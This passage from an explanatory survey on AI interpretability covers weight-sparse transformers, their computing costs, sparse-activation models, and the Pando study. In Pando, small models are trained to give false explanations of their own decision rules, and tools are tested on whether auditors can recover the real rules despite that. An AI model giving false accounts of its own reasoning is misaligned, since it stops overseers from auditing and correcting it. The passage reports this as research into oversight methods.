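The head passes on about +0.94 if the type is +1 and −0.94 if it is −1, and the model closes with a double quotation mark in the first case and a single one in the second.

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two open brackets among 20 tokens average 0.10, but among 40 they average 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it made the mistake they had predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

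The researchers used the circuit to predict an error they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a small edge count. People did not get this far with the packing rule c14.

These were favourable cases, though, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. They only partly understood the third, which tracks a variable's type. For harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

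A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could each be explained separately, which was not true of ordinary models. This makes the sparse models partly decomposable in Lipton's terms, though nobody could simulate one by hand.

### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. This fits the inequality between F and G in the first section, since the ordinary networks of a given size include all the sparse ones.

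Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. The larger network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. A developer can therefore avoid some of the loss of capability by paying to train a larger model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. Better software could reduce this, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They rule out training a leading model this way and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

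So far they have not kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the size limit and the extra computing as unsolved problems.

A related design keeps all the weights but lets only a few neurons be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons and the limit on how many could be active. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons and uses only the 8 that respond most strongly to each token.

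To test whether the neurons made sense, a language model described what activates each neuron, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Some neurons clearly responded to one kind of thing, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

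Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a moderately wider network can make up for the restriction. They fitted the formula

error ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is proportional to the number of neurons and K is the number that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and 2.3 times as many neurons bring it back down. But 64 active neurons is already a severe restriction. The ordinary model that matched the main model's error had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the full cost of the restriction was eight times as many neurons. That is still far cheaper than the 100-fold increase for sparse weights, although the two designs restrict different things and the researchers tested them on different data.

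### Explaining an ordinary model afterwards

Because interpretable networks need so much computing power, developers also try to explain ordinary ones after training. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the numbers inside each. When they changed the number representing quote type in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

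Other tools, like LIME and SHAP, are meant for models that already exist. They are usually hard to test because nobody knows the true explanation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, solved this by training models to follow rules they had chosen. They made 720 versions of a small language model, each trained to follow a random decision tree that used one to four of ten inputs. In one setting, the model uses details such as a car's colour and horsepower to decide whether to buy it. All 720 followed their rules on more than 95% of test cases.

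A person could ask such a model to explain its output, so Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models would respond. They trained a third of the models to give their true rule, a third to give a false rule based on other inputs, and a third to give no explanation.

A language model acting as investigator received ten of each model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then wrote a hypothesis about that model's rule. Another language model used the hypothesis to predict the original model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct.

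| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each input affects the decision. Relevance patching traces the decision back to the inputs in a more elaborate way. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and circuit tracing maps how these concepts affect one another.

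Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. When they were false, relevance patching did better than asking by 5.6 points, and with no trained explanations it did better by 3.3 points. Each figure in the table is uncertain by about two points, so the 3.3-point lead is less certain. The autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable advantage over the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. Scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether an input was part of the rule, while scores from several of the other tools depended more on which input it was. Those tools could detect, for instance, that the model had encoded a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its output.

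The successful tools were better at finding the relevant inputs than at recovering the whole rule. Relevance patching raised the investigator's score for finding inputs from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without explanations, on a 0-to-100 scale that penalizes both missed and wrongly included inputs. But the investigator also needed the thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough. For rules with four inputs, every approach predicted only 57% to 61% of the decisions, when always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60%.

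Some of the tools' advantage might also be available without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. For the models with false explanations, it reached 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which an investigator of a real model would not know.

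The researchers consider their test easy because the rules were short and every input had a name. That makes the failures more worrying for anyone who hopes to audit a large model with these tools. However, the test was harder than necessary in one respect, because the investigator received ten random cases and could not choose its own. Someone with access to the model could change only the car's colour, run the model again and see whether the decision changed.
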